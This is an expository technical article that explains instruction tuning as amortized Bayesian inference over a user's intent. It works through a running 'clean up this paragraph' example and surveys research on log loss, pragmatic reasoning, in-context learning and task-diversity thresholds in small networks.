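# Instruction-tuned language models as amortized Bayesian inference over user intent

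## Instructions as evidence, and what amortized inference is

A user's instruction is evidence about what they want but seldom a full statement of it, because the same words usually fit several possible wishes. According to one account, training a language model on many pairs of instructions and responses teaches it to respond as if it had weighed those possibilities by Bayes' rule, without doing the calculation for each request.

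Developers build these models in stages. Pretraining, by far the largest stage, trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge general body of text. *Controllable AI* (2026) calls the result a base model, which is fluent and knowledgeable but not adapted to any particular task. Instruction tuning, which most technical papers call supervised fine-tuning, continues the same next-token training on pairs of a prompt and a desired response. Preference training moves the model towards responses that raters or a reward model score highly. One common method, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, works directly from pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. Reinforcement learning has the model generate outputs and adjusts it to raise a numerical reward, which may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its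 tests. The last two stages overlap, since much preference training uses reinforcement learning. The openly documented model in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through all four stages in this order.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that pretraining alone does not make a model do what its user asks. Instruction tuning is the usual remedy, and the Bayesian account is mainly about this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes preference training in Bayesian-sounding terms too, as inferring a hidden reward from noisy human preferences. But that reward reflects what raters tend to like rather than what a particular user wants right now.

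### One instruction, three intents

A user pastes in some text and writes "clean up this paragraph". The intent θ is what the user wants done, which the model never observes directly. The instruction x is the words the user gives the model, and the response y is what the model writes or does in reply.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three intents are possible. The user wants errors fixed, or the style rewritten, or the text shortened. The prior is how common each intent is before anyone reads the instruction. The likelihood is how probable it is that a user with a given intent would write this instruction. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each intent and divides by the total, which gives the posterior, the probability of each intent once the instruction has arrived:

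P(θ | x) = P(x | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(x | θ′) P(θ′), with the sum running over every intent θ′.

With invented but reasonable numbers:

| Intent | Prior | Likelihood of "clean up this paragraph" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix errors | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Rewrite the style | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Shorten the text | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The likelihoods add up to one only by coincidence, because they describe three separate groups of users, and the rest of each group's probability goes to other phrasings. The products add up to 0.41, the share of all these users who would write the phrase. Reading the instruction raises the probability of error-fixing from 0.60 to 0.73 and halves the probability of shortening. But more than a quarter of the people who write these words still want something other than corrections.

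A model has to reply, so it needs a distribution over responses. The posterior predictive supplies one by averaging over intents, each weighted by its posterior probability:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | x).

Suppose a light correction that otherwise leaves the sentences alone is the right reply for 90% of users who want errors fixed, 20% of those who want a new style, and none of those who want a shorter text. The posterior predictive probability of a light correction is then 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.70. The intent θ does not appear in the result because we have summed over its possible values.

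### Paying for inference in advance

The calculation in the table is explicit inference, which lists the candidate intents, scores each one, and normalises the scores. It is transparent and, with three intents, trivial. With real users, nobody can list every possible intent, someone has to supply a likelihood for each one listed, and the whole calculation has to be repeated for every request, even an identical one.

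We can also arrive at 0.73 by counting. Suppose we have a record of 1,000 users whose intents are known. Of the 600 who wanted errors fixed, 300 wrote "clean up this paragraph", as did 90 of the 300 who wanted a new style and 20 of the 100 who wanted a shorter text. Of the 410 users who wrote the phrase, 300, or 73%, wanted errors fixed. The count gives the same result as Bayes' rule without applying it. A network that learns to predict intents from instructions does something similar, but it must also generalise to phrasings that the record lacks.

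Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) developed this idea under the name of amortized inference in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*. They wanted to explain how people recognise a word or an object in a few hundred milliseconds, when even approximate Bayesian algorithms tend to need many iterations. They proposed that people (and robots) face many similar inference problems and can do part of the work beforehand. They studied Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some variables depend on others, from causes to observations, and learned conditional distributions from observations back to causes. They proved that simple counts of the kind just described converge on the true conditional probabilities as the number of samples grows.

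Short of that limit, the learned mapping can be wrong, so Stuhlmüller and colleagues used it only to propose answers, which a standard sampling algorithm then accepted or rejected. On a network of 120 variables, large proposals from a poorly trained mapping did worse than ordinary sampling, and did better only after more training. They also tried replacing the counts with a regression. The regression did better with few examples because it generalises quickly, but the counts did better with many because a regression cannot in general represent the posterior exactly. A language model is similar to the regression in that it sees few examples of any one phrasing, must generalise from others, and is not guaranteed to reach the exact posterior.

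*Everything Is Prediction* (Polson, Sokolov and Soyer, 2026) defines inference as amortized when a single mapping is trained once and each new case then needs only a forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost by using the same mapping for all cases.

The idea also has a history in psychology. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) objected that the standard inference algorithms are memoryless, meaning that answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. They doubted that brains work like that, and tested their view with a story in which an enemy tries to bribe the officers of an army. The general defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior has defected and 0.3 if his superior is loyal.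 The 146 participants judged whether particular officers had defected, given what others had done, and rated their confidence.

An easy question asked about a middle-ranking officer, given the behaviour of his two subordinates. A harder one asked about the general, and people could answer it by building on their answer to the easy one. Half the participants got the easy question first and half got it last. Gershman and Goodman put each person's answer to the easy question into the formula for the harder one and compared the result with the person's actual answer. The correlation was 0.28 when the easy question came first and −0.11, indistinguishable from zero, when it came last. A control question with the same structure but no easier question within it showed no correlation in either order. In a second experiment, which measured speed, people answered the harder question faster relative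 to the control if they had already seen the easy one.

This is decent evidence that people reuse inferences, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in answers. Reusing one stored answer within a session is also much simpler than learning a mapping for a whole population of questions. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues later described something closer to what a trained network does. They propose that the brain has a recognition model that maps any query to a probability distribution, with parameters that bring this distribution as close as possible to the true posterior on average across queries. Because the fit is optimized on average, a model with limited resources will be more accurate for common queries than for rare ones.

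### How a listener works out what a speaker meant

The table gives likelihoods without explaining where they come from. Linguists and cognitive scientists have an explicit model of where they might come from, called the Rational Speech Acts framework (RSA). It formalizes the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers choose their words cooperatively and listeners reason backwards from the words to the purpose. In the version in Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, the listener applies Bayes' rule, and the likelihood is the probability that a helpful speaker with a given meaning in mind would have picked this utterance over the alternatives.

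In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) give an example in which a speaker and a listener see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to single out one object and may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

1. A literal listener who hears "blue" splits the probability evenly between the two blue objects. One who hears "circle" is certain.
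2. The speaker chooses words by how well they would work on that literal listener. Formally, the probability of utterance u for object s is proportional to exp(α[log L(s | u) − C(u)]), where L(s | u) is the literal listener's probability for s, C(u) is the cost of saying u, and α sets how strictly the speaker prefers the best option. With α = 1 and equal costs, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" or "square" equally often.
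3. The pragmatic listener hears "blue" and inverts the speaker. With equal priors, the likelihoods of 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle become posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4.

So the listener leans towards the square, because someone who meant the circle had a better word available. A strong enough prior reverses this. With these numbers, "blue" more probably means the circle if the circle was more than one and a half times as likely as the square beforehand.

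The same reasoning, applied to intents instead of objects, explains why shortening has a low likelihood. A user who wanted a shorter text could have written "shorten this", which leaves little doubt, so the vaguer phrase is evidence against that intent.

There is good evidence, within narrow settings, that people interpret words roughly this way. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which participants divided $100 in bets among the objects a speaker might mean. The model, given separately measured priors, closely matched the average bets. But these games involved only a handful of objects and words, and Goodman and Frank note that RSA describes what listeners assume about speakers, which is a separate matter from how rational speakers really are. The distinction matters a good deal for instructions, because if a user never thought to write "shorten this", its absence is weak evidence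 about what they want.

RSA also takes a lot of computation, because in full it compares every utterance the speaker could have produced. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, asked whether a network could learn to do the speaker's part in one pass. Their speaker network saw three images, one of them the target, and produced a description. A listener network, trained beforehand and held fixed, guessed the target from that description. The speaker network was trained to minimize the negative log probability that the listener gave the target, plus a penalty for length. The speaker network never compared alternative descriptions, during training or afterwards.

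On a dataset of colour patches described by real people, where full RSA was infeasible, listeners given the trained speaker's descriptions picked the right patch 94% of the time. This was the best result of any method tried, compared with 67% for a network that described the target while ignoring the other patches. On artificial coloured shapes, the speaker came close to full RSA and was far faster. It also generalized better than the other shortcuts to colours and shapes absent from training. However, it showed language drift: some descriptions stopped looking like ordinary English, because nothing in the loss kept them close to it.

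One of White and colleagues' comparisons poses a problem for the Bayesian account of instruction tuning. A network with the same architecture, trained only to imitate people's descriptions, did clearly worse, and they concluded that some pragmatic skill cannot be learned by observing language alone. Instruction tuning is also imitation, but the comparison does not transfer directly. The networks in the study were small, were trained from scratch on tens of thousands of games, and acted as speakers. An instruction-tuned model acts as a listener, and the responses it imitates come from a person or model that had already interpreted the instruction, so the training data contain the interpretation. Even so, *PragReST* (2026) starts from the finding that large models still struggle with pragmatic inference, and trains them on written-out reasoning about what a speaker could have said instead.

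### Posteriors and responses

A network can amortize two different things. It can output the posterior over the hidden variable, or it can go straight to the response.

In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to sample from a posterior over a hidden variable Z, the chain of reasoning that leads from a question X to an answer Y. The pretrained model supplies the prior, P(Z | X), and the likelihood, P(Y | X, Z). Scoring any one chain is easy, but sampling chains from the posterior is hard because the normalising sum runs over every possible string of text. Hu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model with generative flow networks, a kind of reinforcement learning that trains the model to produce each chain with probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reward-maximising methods tend to settle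 on a few high-scoring outputs. To answer a new question, the tuned model samples chains and then generates answers from each, which approximates the posterior predictive.

Their model, trained only on sums and differences of three or four numbers, solved 40.7% of problems with five numbers, compared with 12.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 5.6% for PPO, a standard reward-maximising method. It also classified sentences from film reviews as subjective or objective better than supervised fine-tuning did with 10 or 20 labelled examples, but slightly worse with 50. Sampling the hidden step seems to help most when data are scarce or the test goes beyond the training range.

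A model built this way for instructions would write out candidate intents for "clean up this paragraph", naming error-fixing in about 73% of its samples, and then respond to each. Hu and colleagues did not try this. An ordinary instruction-tuned model does not output the intent θ. It learns P(y | x) from examples of x and y, using a log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next) that is lowest on average when its probabilities match the true ones. Polson and colleagues still count such a mapping as Bayesian because they treat the predictive distribution as the primary object, but they consider the match approximate for trained language models.

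This makes the account hard to test, because a model that acts on the likeliest intent would correct the errors and stop whether its posterior was 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05 or a far more confident 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point by separating a model's beliefs about the user, the policy that turns those beliefs into choice probabilities, and the final choice. Many beliefs lead to the same choice, so behaviour that looks Bayesian does not establish that the beliefs are Bayesian. To estimate the beliefs, researchers have to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts them from the network's internal activations.

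Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used such probes to detect the sender's intent. In each test message, the sender showed off something they had made, such as a birdhouse. The messages all ended in the same words, and only an earlier clause indicated whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. In all six open models tested, a probe distinguished the two intents perfectly on phrasings it had not been trained on, while a classifier given only which words occurred performed at chance. Probes on two base models scored 0.99, so the representation seems to come from pretraining. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, three of the six models withheld unrequested feedback only 57 to 65% of the time.

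Kwon's probe distinguishes only two classes, so it can't show whether a model represents probabilities like 0.73 and 0.22. But it does show that a model which outputs only responses may carry information about intent that those responses don't use, and that a bad reply to "clean up this paragraph" doesn't necessarily come from a bad inference.

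## The argument and its premises

Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions and responses, without labels for the user's intent. The claim that the model still averages over intents rests on a short probability argument and five premises about how training and users behave in practice.

### What log loss rewards

Suppose each training pair comes about in three steps. A user has an intent θ, which has probability P(θ). The user writes an instruction x with probability P(x | θ). Someone then writes a response y that suits both, with probability P(y | x, θ). The training set contains x and y but not θ.

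Let q(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to response y after instruction x. Its expected log loss is

L(q) = −Σ P(θ) P(x | θ) P(y | x, θ) log q(y | x), where the sum runs over all θ, x and y.

1. The term log q(y | x) does not contain θ, because the network never sees it. We can therefore sum over θ first, and the three probabilities collapse into P(x, y), which is simply how often the pair occurs.
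2. Since P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), the loss is an average over instructions. For each instruction separately, the network has to make −Σ P(y | x) log q(y | x), summed over responses, as small as possible.
3. That quantity is the entropy of P(y | x), which the network cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from P, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible q(y | x) is therefore P(y | x) itself.
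4. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(y | x) = Σ P(θ | x) P(y | x, θ), summed over θ. This is the posterior predictive.

The first three steps do not use Bayes' rule. Log loss pushes the network to match the response frequencies in the data, which are a posterior-weighted average because of how the data arose.

In the running example, 410 of 1,000 users wrote "clean up this paragraph", and a light correction is the right reply for 288 of them (270 who wanted errors fixed and 18 who wanted a new style). If we count every other reply as a single alternative, a network that gives a light correction a probability of 0.70 has an expected log loss of 0.61 nats (natural-logarithm units). A network that treats all 410 users as wanting errors fixed gives a light correction a probability of 0.90 and has an expected loss of 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each alternative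 a probability of 0.5. The network can learn to assign 0.70 without any information that three intents exist.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* for networks that predict sequences. Their θ is a hidden task, such as the bias of a particular coin, and the network predicts each observation from the ones before it. They call the training data "Bayes-filtered". If we collect all the training sequences that begin with the same observations, the tasks behind them occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities, because tasks that make those observations more probable produced more of the sequences. On average, the next observation is then like a draw from the posterior predictive. Drawing the task first and then the data produces this filtering without anyone computing a posterior. The 410 users are a filtered set in this sense.

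Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, restate the result for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They stress that the match is exact only with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimization.

Instruction tuning uses the right loss for this derivation. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives it as the negative log-likelihood of the response given the instruction. The losses on individual tokens add up to the log loss of the whole response, so the derivation applies to both.

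Generating a response token by token, however, can lead the model to treat its own words as evidence about the user. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the prediction of the next token as a sum over the hidden variable, in which one factor is the probability of that variable given all the text so far and the other is the probability of the token given the variable. Once a response opens with "Here is a shorter version", nearly all the probability moves to shortening as the intended task. That is correct in training, where whoever wrote those words had a reason to. In use, the model may have produced them by chance, and they are no evidence about the user. This doesn't harm a single response, because sampling it token by token still yields a draw from P(y | x), but it might harm a longer exchange. Ortega and colleagues avoid the problem in agents with two methods that ordinary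 instruction tuning does not use. They treat the agent's own past actions as interventions, which carry no information about θ, and they train the agent on sequences in which it chose the actions and an expert supplied the targets.

### Five premises

The derivation takes several things for granted, and a different part of the conclusion depends on each.

1. One fixed intent lies behind the instruction. Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, assumes as much when he has every message express "a single and definite intention". A user with two wishes at once is no great difficulty, because θ can stand for the combination. A user who has not decided, or who will decide on seeing the reply, is harder to fit in. The network can still match the frequencies of responses, so the prediction survives. But we can no longer interpret it as resting on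 probabilities of what the user wants, because there is not yet any fact about what the user wants.

2. The training response came from that same intent. Users seldom write the responses themselves. If an annotator writes one after guessing the intent, the guess takes the place of θ and the network learns how annotators guess. Suppose they all read "clean up this paragraph" as a request to fix errors. Then 90% of the training responses are light corrections, and the network learns 0.90 where 0.70 would be right for users. It has reached the minimum of its loss and is still wrong about what people want. Ortega and colleagues' method for imitating experts has the same requirement, since the expert has to know θ.

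3. Training rewards accurate probabilities. Log loss does this, but a reward for pleasing the user does not. If a light correction earns the highest reward on average, a model that maximizes reward should give one every time. It may still need the posterior to work out which response is best, and Ortega and colleagues describe how to train a network towards Bayes-optimal decisions from reward alone. What fails is the equality between the model's output probabilities and the posterior predictive.

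4. The network gets close to the minimum for every instruction. The training loss is an average in which each instruction counts according to its frequency. If an instruction accounts for one training pair in a million, the network can be wrong about it by 5 nats and raise the average by only 0.000005. Ortega and colleagues call reaching the minimum "a very strong assumption", and they expect a good match only for the most probable sequences. On inputs that never occurred in training, accuracy depends on how the network generalizes. Where this premise fails, the network departs from the posterior predictive for those particular instructions, and a low average loss does not reveal it.

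5. Users in deployment resemble those in training. The network's parameters absorb the prior and the likelihood together, so there is no separate prior to adjust. Suppose the model now serves students with strict word limits, of whom 30% want errors fixed, 30% want a new style and 40% want a shorter text, and who phrase their requests as before. The correct posterior for error-fixing falls from 0.73 to 0.47, and the correct probability of a light correction falls from 0.70 to 0.48. The network goes on giving 0.70. Its inference is still Bayesian, but for a different population.

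*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) addresses this last problem in prior-data fitted networks, which learn to make predictions from a small dataset in one pass and have a single prior fixed in their parameters. The network is trained with other datasets placed before the target dataset, so that changing them changes the prior without retraining. A description of the user in the prompt could similarly change a language model's prior, provided the training pairs contained such descriptions and the responses varied with them.

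### From many examples to one instruction

Most of the theory about how close a network gets to Bayesian prediction concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain this as inference about a hidden concept. They assume that every pretraining document has a concept θ, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The concept sets the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model that generates the text. A network that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the preceding text, and it can infer the concept shared by a prompt's examples in the same way.

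Many examples help because the evidence against rival concepts accumulates. Given n examples that share the concept θ*, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each rival concept θ, relative to θ*, by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between θ and θ*. If r settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. Xie and colleagues prove that the error rate then approaches the lowest possible rate if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples.

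Their proof assumes that the network fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the concept belongs to the family used in pretraining. When they trained small networks on synthetic text with five concepts, in-context learning failed for concepts outside those five. Another of their results bears on the premise that the network reaches the minimum for every instruction. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) had almost the same loss on held-out text, 1.33 and 1.35, but the transformer answered 81% of the in-context prompts correctly and the LSTM 96%. These prompts are strings of unrelated examples, which are rare in the pretraining text, so the average loss is a poor guide to how a network handles them.

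Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, drop the assumption of a perfect fit and bound the distance from the Bayesian answer. Their networks predict a number from a set of examples, and the training tasks are a mixture of types, such as linear and nonlinear functions. The expected squared error splits exactly into two parts. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the exact Bayesian predictor, and no amount of training removes it. For a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal weight, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

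m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

Here m is the number of features the network computes, d is the dimension of an example, α describes how smooth the Bayesian predictor is, N is the number of training prompts and p is the number of examples in each. The first term is approximation error, which falls as the network gets larger. The other two come from limited training data. To keep m/(pN) small, a larger network needs more data, from either more prompts or longer ones. The 1/N term depends only on the number of prompts. Each prompt has its own task, so N is also the number of training tasks, and longer prompts cannot make up for too few tasks.

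Some of this carries over to a user who sends one instruction and no examples. The log-loss derivation works for any amount of evidence, and log loss splits in a similar way, into the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the gap, and the entropy of P(y | x), which training cannot remove. It is also reasonable to expect that longer responses cannot make up for covering too few intents. But the formula assumes squared loss and examples whose order is irrelevant, so it is not a sound basis for estimating how many instruction-response pairs a chatbot needs.

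The convergence does not carry over to a single instruction. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the error from not knowing the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. The same would happen if a user sent several independent messages, each with the likelihoods of "clean up this paragraph". The probability that they want something other than error-fixing would be 27% after one message, 17% after two, 4% after five and 0.3% after ten.

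The prior therefore matters far more for one instruction than for a long prompt. According to a bound given by Ortega and colleagues, the Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows θ by at most log(1/P(θ)), however long the sequence. For an intent with a prior of 0.1, the bound is 2.3 nats. This excess is negligible when spread over a hundred observations, but all of it may fall on a single exchange.

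Jiang comes closest to a theory of the single instruction. He defines the ambiguity ε(x) of a message so that the sender's true intention has a posterior probability of at least 1 − ε(x). He then proves that a perfectly fitted model gives every reply a probability within ε(x) of what it would be if the intention were known. For a user who wants errors fixed, the ambiguity of "clean up this paragraph" is 0.27, and the model's 0.70 for a light correction is within 0.27 of the ideal 0.90. For a user who wants a shorter text, the true intention has a posterior of only 0.05, so the ambiguity is 0.95, and the guarantee is so weak that it allows the model's 0.70 for a light correction even though the ideal is zero.

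Jiang leaves such users out by assuming that the intended meaning of any useful message is the dominant one. This is plausible for most messages, but it excludes the cases in which inferring intent is hardest. He also overestimates how much a second message helps, because he states that the ambiguities of two independent messages multiply. That would leave an ambiguity of 7% in the running example, whereas Bayes' rule leaves 17% because it multiplies likelihoods rather than the probabilities of being wrong.

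A single instruction is in one respect an easier case than a prompt full of examples, because an instruction-tuned model is trained on the same format it is used with, whereas Xie and colleagues had to allow for prompts that look unlike the pretraining text. A long instruction can also contain several clues to the user's intent. Xie and colleagues prove that longer examples reduce the error even when some concepts are too similar to tell apart, and something comparable should hold for longer instructions. However, the clues within an instruction are seldom independent, and an instruction does not include a correct answer as a worked example does.

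### Whether the claim could be false

A sceptic can object that the Bayesian description is empty because it fits every possible model. Take any model at all, with response probabilities q(y | x). For each response y, invent an intent θ_y, "the user wants exactly this response", and let its posterior probability after instruction x be q(y | x). Then pick any frequencies P(x) for the instructions and run Bayes' rule backwards:

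P(θ_y) = Σ P(x) q(y | x), summed over x, and P(x | θ_y) = P(x) q(y | x) / P(θ_y).

With this prior and this likelihood, the posterior predictive is exactly q. Even a model that answers every instruction with a weather report therefore counts as doing exact Bayesian inference, under a prior that users always want weather reports.

The objection is sound. Being able to write a model's outputs in this form does not show that the model is Bayesian. For the account to be empirical, it has to make predictions that could turn out wrong. One way to get them is to fix the prior and the likelihood beforehand, from a record of users or by constructing the training data. The account then predicts a probability of 0.70 for a light correction and 0.48 after retraining on the students, whereas intents invented after the fact predict neither number. Researchers have run tests of this kind on small networks,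 where they control the training distribution.

The other way is to require a single θ to account for several observations. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) do this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. If the observations are independent draws from the same distribution once θ is known, a predictor is Bayesian if and only if it is exchangeable, meaning that it gives a sequence the same probability whatever the order of the observations. One consequence is the martingale property. If the predictor samples the next observation from its own probabilities and then predicts again, the new predictions, averaged over the possible samples, must equal the old one.

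A coin of unknown bias shows how a predictor can fail to be Bayesian. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability of heads after h heads in t tosses is (h + 1)/(t + 2), which is 2/3 after a single head. An imagined second toss comes up heads with probability 2/3, which raises the prediction to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2, so the average prediction is still 2/3. By contrast, a predictor that always gives probability 0.9 to a repeat of the last result predicts heads with probability 0.9 after one head. Its average prediction after an imagined second toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so no prior over the coin's bias can produce this behaviour.

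The same test applies to intents. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the user wanting an error fixed, then asks a clarifying question. The probabilities it would assign to that intent after each possible answer, weighted by the probability it assigns to that answer, must average 0.73. Two clues about the same intent should also lead to the same posterior in either order, unless the order itself is informative.

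In ordinary language, order often does carry information, which limits what a failed test can prove. Even the predictor that favors repeats is Bayesian under a different model, in which each toss depends on the one before. Falck and colleagues reported violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. These results are therefore evidence against exchangeable Bayesian inference, which was the right kind for their data, but not against every Bayesian description of a language model.

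Even a model that passed all these tests might not represent intents. Aswadi and colleagues give an example from linear regression in which two different priors, after the same observation, lead to posteriors with different shapes but the same mean. Both posteriors give the same average prediction at a new point, so that prediction cannot show which one a network has. In the running example, a posterior of 0.78 on error-fixing, 0.22 on shortening and zero on a new style also gives a light correction a probability of 0.70. A model with this posterior could be told apart by its other replies, because it would never offer a full rewrite. But if two intents call for exactly the same responses, a model's responses cannot show how it divides its probability between them.

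Longer sequences give more information about a network's implicit posterior. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) states the principle that, under suitable conditions, the uncertainty in a posterior is equivalent to a set of predictions about all future data. Aswadi and colleagues use this to recover the network's posterior. They have the network extend a sequence many times, then they estimate θ from each completed sequence and take the distribution of the estimates as the posterior. On small networks and familiar prompts, the result was close to the exact posterior. On regression prompts unlike those in training, it matched neither of the two posteriors they compared it with, and they could not tell whether the network or the method was at fault. They do not know whether the method works for large language models.

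A single instruction followed by a single response does not provide such a sequence, and Falck and colleagues point out that one-step predictions alone do not determine a posterior. The log-loss argument therefore supports a claim about the probabilities of responses, but it does not show whether a network also represents the probabilities of intents.

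## Small networks measured against exact Bayesian answers

According to the log-loss argument, a network that reaches the minimum of its loss outputs the posterior predictive. Testing this requires problems with a known Bayesian answer, which rules out ordinary language. Researchers therefore train small networks on coin, urn and regression problems, where they choose the prior over the hidden task θ.

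### Comparing a network with a Bayesian agent

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on 14 kinds of task, each lasting 20 steps. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state forward. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted successive draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter, such as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and learned from log loss. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the network repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown average payoffs and learned from reward. It had to balance trying the less familiar lever against pulling the one that had paid better so far. The optimal strategy can be computed for both kinds of task.

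For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks' predictions and the exact ones. For the bandit tasks, they compared rewards, because several strategies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents on both measures. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training, then converged on the same Bayesian behaviour.

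Two systems can give the same outputs but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also used a test from computer science. One machine simulates another if we can translate every state of the second into a state of the first that produces the same outputs from then on. The researchers gave both systems the same observations, trained a separate small network to translate the states, and checked how much the outputs changed.

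Translating the LSTM's states into the Bayesian agent's states worked very well. The reverse translation was not always accurate, probably because the LSTM stores more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same evidence about a coin, so the Bayesian agent ends in the same state after either sequence. The LSTM may end in a different state after each, and its state then can't be determined from the Bayesian agent's.

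The internal states of untrained networks were often about as easy to translate as those of trained ones, because a random recurrent network tends to reach a different state after each input history. The agreement in outputs is therefore the informative part of the test.

These tasks have exact formulas. For problems without one, researchers can compare a network with slow sampling methods that closely approximate the posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes work of this kind by Reuter and colleagues, whose transformers often matched the sampling methods. The paper covers both synthetic and real datasets.

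Mikulik and colleagues drew a new task for every training sequence, so their networks had no fixed list of tasks to memorize. A set of instruction-response pairs, by contrast, contains a finite number of intents, and this difference matters a great deal.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, M, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task is a list of eight hidden weights. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a target, the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. A transformer has to predict each target from its inputs and the examples before it. They drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution and generated all the training data from those tasks, with new inputs and new noise each time.

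There are two natural Bayesian predictors for this problem, and they differ only in their priors:

- The memorizing predictor has a prior of 1/M on each training task and zero on everything else. It estimates the weights as an average of the M training tasks, in which task i counts in proportion to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²). Eᵢ is the task's total squared error on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise.
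- The generalizing predictor has the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior. It amounts to ridge regression, a standard method that fits the weights to the examples while pulling them towards zero.

Suppose the training data came from only two coins, with chances of heads of 0.3 and 0.7. After 20 heads in 20 tosses, the memorizing predictor gives the next toss a 0.70 probability of heads, because neither training coin lands heads more often than that. A generalizing predictor that starts with all biases equally likely gives 21/22, or about 0.95. The memorizing predictor is correct if only those two coins exist, but the generalizing predictor's answer is much better for a new coin.

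For any finite number M of training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so a network that minimizes its loss should match it. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched it and performed badly on new tasks. With more tasks, the transformer's predictions diverged from the memorizing predictor's. With tens of thousands, it solved new regression problems about as well as ridge regression, the best possible method for them, but was less accurate than the memorizing predictor on its training tasks.

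To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks, M, fixed and increased the number of training sequences per task. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training made the network more specialized to those tasks, as expected. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression. The task-diversity threshold therefore lay between these two values for this network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer.

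Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network simply stores its training tasks imprecisely. The transformer did better on new tasks than a version of the memorizing predictor that blurs each stored task into a small cloud, even when they chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks. They also found that the threshold only roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of weights in each task, from 8 to 16 to 32. The volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number, so the transformer does not need examples from every region of the space.

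### Transient generalization

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed a two-layer transformer through training on the same kind of problem. By the end, it matched the memorizing predictor if it had trained on 128 tasks or fewer, and ridge regression if it had trained on 362 or more. This threshold is far below the one Raventós and colleagues found, so the threshold depends on the network and the training procedure.

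With 16 to 128 training tasks, the network's error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialized, a pattern called transient generalization. Stopping training early would give a network that handles new tasks fairly well, but the training loss wouldn't show when to stop, because it kept improving as that ability was lost.

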